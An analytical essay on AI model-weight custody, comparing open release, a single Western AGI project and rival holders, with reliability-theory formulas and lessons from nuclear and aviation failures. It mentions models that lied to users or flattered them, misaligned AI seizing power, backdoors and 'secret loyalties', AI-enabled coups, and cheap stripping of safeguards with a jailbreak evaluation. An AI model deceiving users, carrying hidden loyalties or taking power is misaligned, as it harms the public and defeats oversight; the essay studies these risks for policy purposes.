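Publishing a model adds little to what an intelligence service can do, because it can already train its own or steal one, but it adds much more for someone with a grudge, modest skills and a rented server. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests after an attempt to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The result applies only to the versions tested. But even better safeguards would not last long, since the House Homeland Security Committee says that stripping them from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The committee also cites public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used an open-source hacking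 tool with a DeepSeek model.

Howard replies that most people are not malicious and will use the same models to protect themselves. A bank with a security team can do that, but a rural water company with one part-time technician probably can't unless its software supplier does the work. Having more defenders than attackers helps even less against a pathogen that needs only one release. Howard's better answer to that threat is to guard the equipment, much as Bostrom would limit who can own a DNA synthesis machine. Howard argues that if AI can find a route to a weapon, it can also show defenders what to secure. He admits that securing it all would be a big job, and attackers would have a model published today before that job was done.

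### Open weights from a few developers

A developer can't take back a model it has published, but nobody can make it publish the next one. Chinese companies are now the default source of open models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee says that the leading Chinese companies make heavy losses and survive on state investment and subsidised computing. It also says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The dependence the committee describes is plausible, although it wants Americans to stop using these models and chooses its evidence accordingly. For example, a hospital that switches from an American provider to an open Chinese model still needs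 somebody to pay for the next version.

Funding for open-weight models is less secure elsewhere. Brookings notes that venture capitalists have invested far less in open-weight companies than in OpenAI and Anthropic. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted about 20 laboratories releasing high-quality models in each of the two countries in November 2025. This partly answers the worry about a few developers, although many of the American laboratories released smaller models under stricter licences.

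A better reply is that existing copies keep working, so the hospital could go on summarising patient notes with its current model for years. A security team would be worse off, because attackers with newer models would soon find holes that the team's old model missed.

Howard's argument is about power, and chips are a more serious problem for it because publishing a model does not spread them. If each copy of Kimi K3 runs on 64 accelerators, a company with 100,000 could run about 1,500 copies. The open letter therefore asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and Hedlin notes that some open models are small enough to run on a personal device. Defenders also may not need as many chips as an attacker. An opposition party could check its own servers with a single copy, although responding to many forged recordings might take far more.

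## The case for several rival holders

Rival AI companies already have the chips to run a powerful model at scale, while people who download a published model may not. Some people therefore prefer leaving the strongest models with a handful of companies to giving them to a single custodian or publishing them. These companies would guard their own weights, compete for customers and monitor one another.

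Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one holder with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Some plans for governing AI would merge the Western developers, which in practice means the American ones, into one project or close all but the leader. Either plan would require heavy involvement by the US government. Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but they call their work a rough research note and say the answer is very unclear.

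### Racing, power and security

Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging Western AI companies into a single project would improve safety less than it seems. Companies that fear being overtaken may neglect safety, and a single project would have no Western competitor to fear. But teams inside the project can still race each other, and a government can regulate a race between companies without merging them. Competition also sometimes makes companies more careful. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

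Pooling all the American chips in one state project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. It might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a large state project might be slow and less inventive. A government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop for safety.

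A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Should there be just one western AGI project?* thought a merger would slow progress massively, and argued that this had happened to fusion research when funding went to one reactor design. Another replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics. Anyone who wants more time for safety research might welcome a delay. A co-author answered that bureaucracy is a poor way to gain that time, because it makes a project less competent at everything, including safety.

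Hadshar and Davidson object to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. Without competitors, few outsiders would have both the skill to recognise wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Customers would lose too, because a monopolist could keep its best model for itself without losing business to rivals. The project would also be closer to the government, because it would not have to share the president's attention with other projects. Lawmakers could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media, and could let many companies resell its models, but a government can drop such rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

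A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better government help with security. It would also be a more valuable target, and might attract serious attacks before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think that a merger would do more to keep the model weights from minor groups than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues see a similar limit to what security can achieve, but they think its main purpose is to keep terrorists out.

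The verdict against a merger could change if the government could secure one project but not several, if regulation failed to restrain the race between companies, or if China could not keep up. It could also change if somebody designed a single project that reliably limited its own power, though Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing design. They add that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. That is probably right, but nobody choosing between the arrangements knows which version will result. One commenter, who had been drafting a similar post, stopped weighing the benefits of a government project after concluding that the administration would appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. A bad appointment does less damage if it affects only one of several companies.

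### Seizing power with fewer people

Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the ministries, and technicians have to keep the telephones and electricity working. Any of them can refuse, slow down or warn the newspapers. In 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could replace these people with AI systems loyal to it.

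Suppose an interior minister wants to arrest the leaders of the opposition. Today the minister needs police commanders, prosecutors, prison staff and the analysts who locate the leaders. If AI systems that obeyed only the minister did the surveillance, drafted the warrants and directed the drones, perhaps a dozen people would have to agree, and far fewer people than today could betray the plan.

The loyalty could be open, if the government bought systems built to obey whoever is in charge. It could also be hidden. Forethought calls undetected biases in an AI system towards its developers or a small group "secret loyalties". For example, a model might give thousands of civil servants advice that slightly favours one faction, or it might contain a backdoor, a hidden instruction that changes its behaviour when somebody sends the right signal.

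Both dangers are greatest with a single holder. Engineers at a rival company are among the few people who could find a backdoor, and they would want to announce it. If several companies sell models of similar strength, a legislature or a court can use one company's model to check what another company is doing. If there is only one project, the conspirators have the best model, and everyone who might resist them has a weaker one or none.

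A single AI project much stronger than all others would be a worry even if its leaders were honest. People behave decently partly because they need the cooperation and good opinion of others who are about as powerful as they are. The leaders of such a project would need neither, and the project would attract people who want that kind of power. If its leaders stayed benevolent, everyone else would still depend on their permission.

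Hadshar and Davidson concede in a footnote that rivalry also has a drawback here, since a chief executive in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping the internal checks that would catch a secret loyalty. Competition also exposes only the models that companies sell, because rivals cannot examine those kept for internal use. A company with a comfortable lead could sell last year's model at a high price and keep the new one for itself.

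### The weakest holder

Several commenters on LessWrong thought that Hadshar and Davidson had underrated the advantages of a single project. One argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest, because a thief needs just one copy. Aaron Scher illustrated this with invented numbers. If an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project, and a 33% chance against each of three companies because the attacker's effort is divided, the chance of at least one theft is 70%. To match the single project, each company would have to hold the attacker's chance to about 21%. The calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent.

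Hadshar and Davidson agreed that a single project would probably be more secure, but argued that security only needs to be high enough for the danger. If five companies all reach that level, the extra security of a single project makes little difference. They expected the US government to be able to protect two to five projects at level 4, and perhaps level 5, of a five-level security scale. The top levels are meant to resist intelligence services.

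The answer is reasonable if the companies reach the required level. But Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run suggests that two years later at least one leading company was still short of its own standard. Rivals may also be well behind it, and customers have little way of knowing.

Another objection was that more projects mean more people who might leak secrets or spy. Hadshar and Davidson doubted that a single project would employ fewer people. In their example, the government merges three companies of 100 employees each and adds money to beat China, and the new project employs 1,000. Their reply depends on this growth, because a merged project that kept the staff at 300 would still have fewer separate systems to guard.

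The deepest disagreement was about AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share their developers' aims seize power themselves. Scher borrowed Bostrom's urn analogy, treating each new AGI as a ball drawn from an urn in which some of the balls are misaligned systems. More developers means more draws. If each draw carried a 5% risk, for example, five independent draws would carry a combined risk of about 23%. Scher thinks attackers have the advantage, so a well-behaved AI built three months earlier would not protect anyone from a bad one.

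Davidson replied that one good developer might help the rest by finding and sharing a way to make AI systems safe, or by producing experimental evidence of danger that the others could not ignore. He would rather have five projects of which two have solved the safety problem than one project with a 40% chance of having solved it, because the single project leaves a 60% chance that nobody has a safe system. The argument works only if two safe systems can contain three unsafe ones. Davidson expected this to hold for the next few years, but thought it could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

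Scher also doubted that companies would share a solution, since doing so would give competitors valuable secrets. They returned to the subject in 2025, after several companies had released models that plainly lied to users. Scher had seen many customers switch to these models because they were more capable, and had done the same. This was some evidence against the hope that customers would reward safety, although OpenAI had also withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered people too much. Davidson largely agreed and had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

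That is a narrower claim than the general case for competition. Adding a second holder ends the monopoly. A sixth adds less protection against capture, but it still means another set of weights to guard and another competitor in the race. The best number of holders depends on how likely AI takeover is compared with a human seizure of power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate, and they had not modelled the trade-off.

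A coup carried out with AI may also make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI, and cannot easily have people supervise it at the same time. A failed or half-finished coup could therefore leave the AI in power. If so, a single project that is easy to capture protects less well against AI takeover than its supporters assume.

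### Training in one place and services in many

Hadshar and Davidson also describe a compromise. One closely watched project would do all the pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. It would also test the resulting models for catastrophic risks, but do almost nothing else. Several private companies, perhaps more than five, would get access to models close to the best, adapt them for particular uses and compete to sell them.

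A hospital, for instance, would buy a diagnostic assistant from one of these companies and could switch to another if the price rose. The company would test the assistant for medical errors, while the training project would already have tested whether the underlying model could help people make biological weapons. Since the project could not sell services, it could not charge the hospital a monopoly price or use the profits to influence elections. The project would also have no domestic rival to race against, because no other Western developer could train a stronger model.

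But the service companies would all depend on one supplier. If the project's director cut off a company that had criticised the government, that company would have no other source. Someone would have to make sure they all got access on equal terms, and whoever did this would also hold a great deal of power. The project would also still need AI agents for its own research. A director with those agents, the newest model and a large share of the country's chips could misuse them without selling anything.

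*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that specialised auditors examine how the project manages risk and that a separate team estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. The project would also prepare plans for the theft of model weights and for an attempt by insiders to seize power. These protections would make it harder for a junior faction to act unnoticed. They would do less to constrain the director if the auditors depended on the director for their jobs and their access to the logs. Hadshar and Davidson ask what "concretely would stop a centralized project from ignoring the checks" once it had become very powerful, and these protections do not solve that problem.

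They also suggest supervising several developers more closely, for example by requiring a central body to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. Scher thought regulation this strict amounts to centralisation. Davidson disagreed, because the companies would still own separate models. If the regulator became corrupt, it could block new training runs, but the companies would keep the models they already had, and one of them could help investigators.

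A leading developer could also be stopped from getting too far ahead. Forethought suggests requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. That would keep rivals close enough to be useful, but it would also create more copies for thieves to target.

### Rivals with the same investors and the same government

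Competition checks a company only if its rivals are free to act against it, but the leading American companies share investors and suppliers. Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips, even though Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft, long OpenAI's main backer, agreed in 2025 to invest in Anthropic as well. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips they all use. A blockade of Taiwan would leave existing data centres running but stop every company's expansion at once.

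Companies with shared investors might still expose each other's misconduct. An engineer at Google who found a backdoor in Claude, for example, would have good reasons to report it. But a large investor in both companies would lose money from a scandal at either, and a supplier that is also a competitor can put pressure on its customer. Competitors can also cooperate, as the heads of several companies did when they endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Companies that can agree to delay a dangerous model can also agree to keep prices high or exclude outsiders, so the cooperation that supporters of custody want weakens rivalry as a safeguard.

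The companies' shared dependence on the government is more serious. A business that lost Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 could still use a competitor's older model, so having several companies softened the interruption. But OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the same administration's request. If the people who captured a model were in the White House, they could send the same order to every American company. Rivalry therefore protects much better against a rogue chief executive than against a rogue president. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge part of this when they say that the good versions of both arrangements depend on the US government doing its job well.

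In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, published shortly after the suspension of Fable 5, Asawa and Gonzalez propose new non-profit institutions as a check on AI companies, with enough computing power and staff to do frontier research themselves. These institutions would train independent experts and share knowledge without necessarily publishing weights. Asawa and Gonzalez warn that rules confining frontier development to a few companies would make those companies single points of failure for the businesses that build on them. They add that officials already depend on advice from the people they are supposed to regulate. Outside evaluators are a limited check because the companies decide who gets access, when, and how much of the evaluation the public sees.

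Such an institution could examine a suspicious model even if every competitor chose to stay silent. Asawa and Gonzalez want the government, companies and philanthropists to fund it permanently, so it would depend partly on the organisations it was meant to check. A permanent endowment would help more than an annual grant, which a minister could cancel in retaliation. The institution would also need a legal right to examine the companies' unreleased models, since a conspirator would use those.

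Rivals in other countries are harder for an American president to control. Washington cannot withdraw the copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded. If an American model were captured, an opposition party's most dependable alternative might come from China. The party would then have to worry about secret loyalties in the Chinese model, although its own experts could at least look for them because they would have the weights.

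## Does adding holders make failure less likely? What reliability theory says

Supporters of rival holders argue that each extra holder gives customers another fallback, while critics argue that it gives thieves another target. Formulas from reliability engineering show how much a new holder raises the risk of theft and lowers the risk that customers lose access.

### Series, parallel and two ways to fail

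A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. The usual remedy is to add a spare. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how aviation regulators judge safety, shows how this lowers the calculated risk. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in some period, and an independent second part with the same chance of failing can do the same job, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Laboratory tests could not demonstrate a rate that low. American regulators want every safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and manufacturers can support such a figure only by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent parts.

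Parts that back each other up are in parallel, and the system works as long as one of them does. Parts are in series when the system needs all of them, like the links of a chain, so each part added in series is another that can make the system fail.

The same parts can be in series for one kind of failure and in parallel for another. For example, a gas pipe might have two valves, one after the other. If one valve sticks open during a fire, the other can still stop the gas. But the second valve also makes it more likely that the heating will fail on a freezing night, because either valve can cut off the gas by sticking shut. Fitting the valves side by side on two branches of the pipe reverses both results, so no arrangement of two valves lowers both risks.

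Giving more holders a full copy of a model helps protect against lock-out, because users can turn to any holder that still works. But it also adds ways for the weights to leak, because they stay secret only if every holder keeps them secret. In reliability theory, the copies are in parallel against lock-out and in series against a leak.

### What each extra holder changes

Suppose n independent custodians each hold a full copy. Let p be the chance that a given custodian leaks the model in a year, and q the chance that it locks its users out. One custodian avoids a leak with probability 1 − p, and all n of them avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

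P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Users lose all access only if every custodian fails:

P(total lock-out) = qⁿ

The table uses p = 2% and q = 5%, which are illustrations and not estimates for any company.

| Holders with full copies | At least one leak in a year | Total lock-out in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| 100 | 87% | Practically zero |

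Adding a second holder cuts the risk of lock-out by 4.75 percentage points and raises the risk of a leak by just under two. A third raises the risk of a leak by nearly two more points, but can cut the risk of lock-out by at most the remaining quarter of a point. Almost all the benefit comes from the first extra holder or two, while the risk of a leak keeps rising. Davidson similarly guesses that two AGI projects might be better than either one or six, although he was thinking mainly about power and racing.

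The lock-out column slightly overstates the risk of lock-out, since two custodians that fail in the same year may not be down at the same time. But it leaves out the harm to users who depend on a single custodian. A hospital that built its software around one custodian's model will face a few weeks of disruption when that custodian fails, even if four others are working normally.

The totals in the leak column apply only if every holder is equally careful. If one of the five were replaced by a company with a 20% chance of leaking, the total would rise from 9.6% to 26%. Later entrants may well be less careful, if only because they have less money for security.

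The risk of a leak grows with years in the same way as it grows with holders. One custodian guarding a model for ten years runs the same 18% risk as ten custodians guarding it for one year, and five custodians over ten years run a 64% risk. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that a betrayal by an employee is unlikely on any given day but becomes likely over time, according to Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017). Lock-outs accumulate too, but users can recover from most of them. For leaks, only the years before an equally good model is publicly available to download matter.

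### Splitting the key

A company can encrypt a model's weights and divide the short decryption key among several people or organisations, so custodians do not have to hold full copies. In threshold custody, a set number of custodians, such as two of three, must act together to unlock the weights.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic method for splitting a key among trustees. If the key is the number 7, for example, it can be hidden in a straight line that starts at 7 on the vertical axis of a graph and rises by 3 with every step to the right. After one, two and three steps the line is at 10, 13 and 16, and each of three trustees gets one of those points. Any two trustees can redraw the line and read off the 7. One trustee alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can start anywhere on the axis. Real systems use huge whole numbers and arithmetic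 that wraps round like a clock, so that one point gives no information at all. To require three trustees, the method uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

Let p now be the chance that a trustee's share leaks and q the chance that a trustee loses a share or cannot use it. With a two-of-three rule, a thief needs at least two shares. There are three possible pairs, plus the case in which all three leak:

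P(leak) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.12%

The key is out of reach if at least two trustees drop out, so the same formula applies with q in place of p:

P(lock-out) = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 0.73%

| Rule | Leak in a year | Lock-out in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| Three of three | 0.0008% | 14% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.12% |

Three-of-three makes theft extremely difficult, but losing one share locks everyone out. Two-of-three protects against both theft and loss better than a single holder does, which no arrangement of two parts can do. John von Neumann had a similar idea in 1956, while trying to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. According to Downer, von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer.

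Larger groups can do better still. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991), the economist Raaj Sah describes a theorem by Moore and Shannon that a designer can build a system that never fails, even from poor parts, by using enough of them. Sah thinks this is of little use to organisations because complete reliability takes an infinite number of parts, and because misunderstandings between people reduce reliability as the group grows.

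The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design such schemes, ran into the drawback of three-of-three in November 2025. It had held an election on an online system called Helios, with three trustees who each kept part of the key. Counting the votes required all three parts, and one trustee, Moti Yung, had lost his. The association's announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), calls this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and says that nobody can now recover the result. The rule was meant to stop two trustees from colluding. heise online's *WTF* remarks that collusion seemed to a group of cryptographers a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

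The association decided to vote again under a two-of-three rule, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025). Readers commenting on the post noticed that this lets two trustees collude, which the first rule had prevented. One of them, Clive Robinson, recommended three-of-five, which stops any two trustees from colluding and still works if two lose their keys. However, it needs five trustworthy people, three of whom must be available to open the file. The cryptographers could vote again, but a company that lost the only key to its weights would have to pay for the training run again.

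A split key protects weights only while they are in storage. The accelerators need the decrypted weights in memory to answer customers, so a model that serves customers day and night stays decrypted the whole time. Once the trustees have unlocked the weights, an engineer with enough access to those machines can copy them without asking the trustees. A split key also doesn't protect against jailbreaks.

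Threshold custody is therefore an option only for models that nobody is running, such as a backup or a model held back until defences improve. Suppose one custodian runs a model and three trustees guard an encrypted backup under a two-of-three rule. With the same invented rates, the yearly chance of a leak from either place is about 2.1%. Users lose the model altogether only if the custodian fails and the trustees cannot open the backup, a chance of about 0.04%. Two custodians with full copies would have a 4% chance of a leak and a 0.25% chance of losing the model, so the backup arrangement is safer on both counts. Recovery would be slower, though, because somebody has to find the chips and staff to start the model again.

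### Failing together

All these figures assume that one holder's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Downer describes several occasions when engineers wrongly believed this about their own backups.

In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to assume an instrument fault if their gauges showed all four engines failing. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded and shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and fluid. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its backup was identical and shut down for the same reason within a fraction of a second.

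Five AI companies could have the same problem as Ariane if they all ran the same faulty server software, or the same problem as the DC-10 if they all rented space in the same data centre.

Engineers often allow for such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. They divide each part's chance of failure into an independent portion and a shared portion, β, that takes out every part at once:

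P(total lock-out) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

If β is a tenth and q is still 5%, the shared portion is 0.5% and the independent portion is 4.5%. With five holders, the independent term falls to about 0.00002%, so the total is almost exactly 0.5%, which is 16,000 times the figure in the first table. Adding more holders would make no visible difference.

Shared causes have much less effect on leaks. If a tenth of p is also shared, the chance of at least one leak among five holders falls only from 9.6% to 8.9%, because some leaks now happen together. Dependence between holders therefore removes most of the benefit of having many holders but little of the added risk of a leak. It also makes two-of-three custody considerably worse, raising the chance of a leak to 0.3% and of a lock-out to 1.1%, though this arrangement is still better than a single holder.

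Nobody has measured β for AI companies. For lock-outs among American companies it is probably well above a tenth, since one administration interrupted Anthropic's strongest models and held back OpenAI's in the same summer. If half of all lock-outs had shared causes, the risk with five holders would still be 2.5%, half the risk with a single company. Adding a second holder under a different government, with different software and suppliers, would then reduce the risk more than adding three more in California.

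### When each holder can decide for everyone

A custodian might also publish a model in the mistaken belief that doing so is beneficial. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes N people who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for leaks.

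In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the true value of acting is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it to be positive. The chance that at least one person acts is already about 50% with four people, and about 58% with five. Nobody in the model is selfish or careless, but the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. They also tell the story of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859 to hunt, something many other people could have done but hadn't.

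When an action needs everyone's consent, as under the three-of-three rule or with a veto in the UN Security Council, the most pessimistic member decides. This leads to too little action, rather than the excess that results from letting any one member act alone.

Thirty years earlier, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) had put both cases into one model. It compares a polyarchy, in which either of two firms can go ahead with a project, with a hierarchy, in which two offices must both approve it. If each reviewer accepts a given project with probability a, the polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − a)² and the hierarchy with probability a². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

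Suppose the projects are proposals to publish a model, and each of two custodians independently approves 80% of the harmless ones and 10% of the harmful ones. If either can publish alone, 96% of the harmless models and 19% of the harmful ones are published. If both must agree, the figures are 64% and 1%. The two rules give different results only when the custodians disagree, which happens with 32% of the harmless proposals and 18% of the harmful ones. If harmless and harmful proposals are equally common, letting either custodian publish is better only if a harmful release does less than about 1.8 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. Hardly anyone would put the ratio that low for a model that could help with a pathogen.

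Reviewers may also change their standards to suit the arrangement. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a firm in a polyarchy should be stricter, because it knows that nobody will check its decision and that other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees. An office in a hierarchy can be laxer. In one version of their model, where good and bad projects matter equally, this adjustment is enough to make the polyarchy better whenever most projects are bad. AI companies in a race may not become stricter, because a company that waits can lose customers to one that doesn't.

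Committees fall between the two extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, work out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, which is the question of threshold custody applied to decisions. Bostrom and colleagues also favour votes in many situations. If the five people in their example decided by majority, the chance of a harmful decision would drop from 58% to about 3%. People who cannot consult each other can instead require a higher estimated value before they act. Under one set of assumptions, each of two people should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. One precedent for waiting is from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. They kept to this until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

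Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress came from people who ignored the majority, which counts against their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought that nobody should. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession. In reply to the objection, Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made some extra independence useful. The objection is easier to answer for AI models, because Ellsberg leaked documents, and an engineer who discovers that a faction has captured a company can likewise tell a newspaper without posting the weights.

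### Guards who know about the other guards

Unlike spare engines, people often put in less effort when others are doing the same job. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In 2004, Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the facilities less secure, and gave three reasons.

One is that an added part can fail in a way that destroys all the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his illustration, in which 40% of jet-engine failures also destroy the aircraft's other engines, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. An aircraft with one engine then has a 1% chance of crashing. With two engines the chance falls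 to 0.8%, but with three it rises to 1.2%. Boeing chose two engines for its 777 after an analysis of this kind.

The beta-factor model leaves out this effect because it assumes the shared danger stays the same however many parts there are. AI companies may be more like Sagan's engines, since an accident at one could lead a frightened government to suspend them all. If a tenth of each company's lock-outs led to a general suspension, the yearly risk of total lock-out would be 1.2% with two companies, 2.5% with five and 4.9% with ten, which is barely lower than with one.

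Sagan's second reason is shirking, where people take less care because they believe that others will do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short formal model, also finds that adding backups can make a system less reliable because of free-riding. At an AI company, five managers might all approve a request to copy the weights, each assuming that one of the others had asked why the copy was needed.

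The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had two rubber O-rings in each critical joint of its booster rockets. Four managers at the company that built the boosters wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold had stiffened both. Other scholars explain the decision differently. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, for instance, thinks NASA had gradually come to accept risky conditions as normal.

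Norman, who studies how people use technology, adds that the most dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in their way, for example by propping open locked doors with waste baskets. A researcher who needs three signatures to load a model each morning has a strong reason to leave it loaded overnight.

The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn replied to Sagan in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004). He accepts that guards affect one another but shows that the result depends heavily on how much each extra guard weakens the others. In Sagan's shirking model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its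 current level. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. If the reduction is 5%, the force's effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there. No public data show which assumption is right.

Bunn also thinks adding people can make each of them more reliable. Some guards at American power plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger staff also makes possible a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone with something dangerous. An AI company could apply the same rule to anyone who handles model weights. Bunn's most useful suggestion is to test defenses with mock attacks, since real ones are too rare to provide data.

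In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) turned Sagan's reasons into a computer simulation. It starts with eight guards where ten are needed, and managers keep hiring until security looks adequate. In the conference version of the work, infiltration could make this policy backfire. The managers' capacity to supervise stayed the same while the force grew, so infiltrators got in more easily, security fell and the managers hired even more people. Security recovered when supervision grew along with the force. Shirking wasted effort but reversed the gains only when infiltration was also a problem. Overcompensation alone did not make security fall, but over a longer period it left the system more exposed to infiltration.

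The simulation tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it cannot show how often any of this happens. The proposed remedy is still sensible, and it applies to custodians as well as guards. A government that wants five companies to hold dangerous models needs enough inspectors for all five. If it has enough for only two, the other three will guard their weights with little oversight.

### Why capture does not fit

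Suppose each of five custodians has a 1% chance of capture in a year, independent of the others. The chance that somebody captures at least one is 4.9%, and the chance that somebody captures all five is one in ten billion. The real danger is that someone controls a model no uncaptured holder can match, and its probability depends on how the models compare, which neither figure reflects. If one company is far ahead of the rest, the probability is 1%, however many weaker rivals it has. If all five are level, it is the chance of capturing all of them, which could be far higher than one in ten billion because a single government order could capture them together.

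The harm also depends on how much power the captured holder has. Sah compares societies to investors, who get the same average return from dividing their money among several managers as from trusting one, but with smaller swings. On that reasoning, five equal custodians are captured five times as often as one, each time with a fifth of the power at stake. If harm is proportional to power, the expected harm is the same as with one custodian. If harm rises with the square of power, so that someone with twice the power can do four times the damage, five custodians cut the expected harm to a fifth. Sah gives a reason to expect something like the second case: one bad dictator can ruin a country so badly in a few years that it stays poor long afterwards.

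One answer is that a society with few powerful posts can fill them more carefully. Imperial China did this for two thousand years, and the emperor himself sometimes supervised the examinations. Sah replies that candidates learn to pass the examination, and that nobody can foresee which qualities the job will need later. Both problems would affect any government that tried to choose a permanent custodian for AI.

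The formulas also treat failure as an accident with a fixed probability. But someone trying to capture a custodian chooses a target, and a lone custodian is the most tempting one, so the 1% probability of failure is likely to change with the number of holders.

Threshold custody, which requires a set number of trustees to unlock a stored model, helps only in part. Under a two-of-three rule, an attacker must win over two trustees to unlock the model, but if all three must agree, an attacker who wins over one can block access and demand concessions from everyone else. If the model is already running, an attacker can ignore the trustees and take over the company that operates it.

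## How custodians of nuclear weapons, smallpox and software exploits have failed

The failure rates in the formulas were invented because AI companies have guarded powerful models for only a few years. Other custodians have a longer record. Governments have guarded nuclear weapons since 1945 and the smallpox virus since the disease died out in the late 1970s, and intelligence agencies have kept secret collections of software flaws for decades.

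*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects studies of four countries whose governments came close to losing control of nuclear weapons during political upheavals. Tertrais counts nine countries that have built such weapons (he leaves out Israel), so nearly half have had a crisis of this kind. No complete weapon is known to have been stolen from any of them.

Near misses are hard to interpret. When two airliners almost collide, the episode is evidence both that collisions can happen and that pilots avoid them. In a chapter of the book, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan suggest asking how many safeguards failed, what prevented the disaster and what the organisation changed afterwards. A near miss is some evidence of safety if a planned safeguard prevented the disaster, but weaker evidence if luck did.

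### "Always" and "never"

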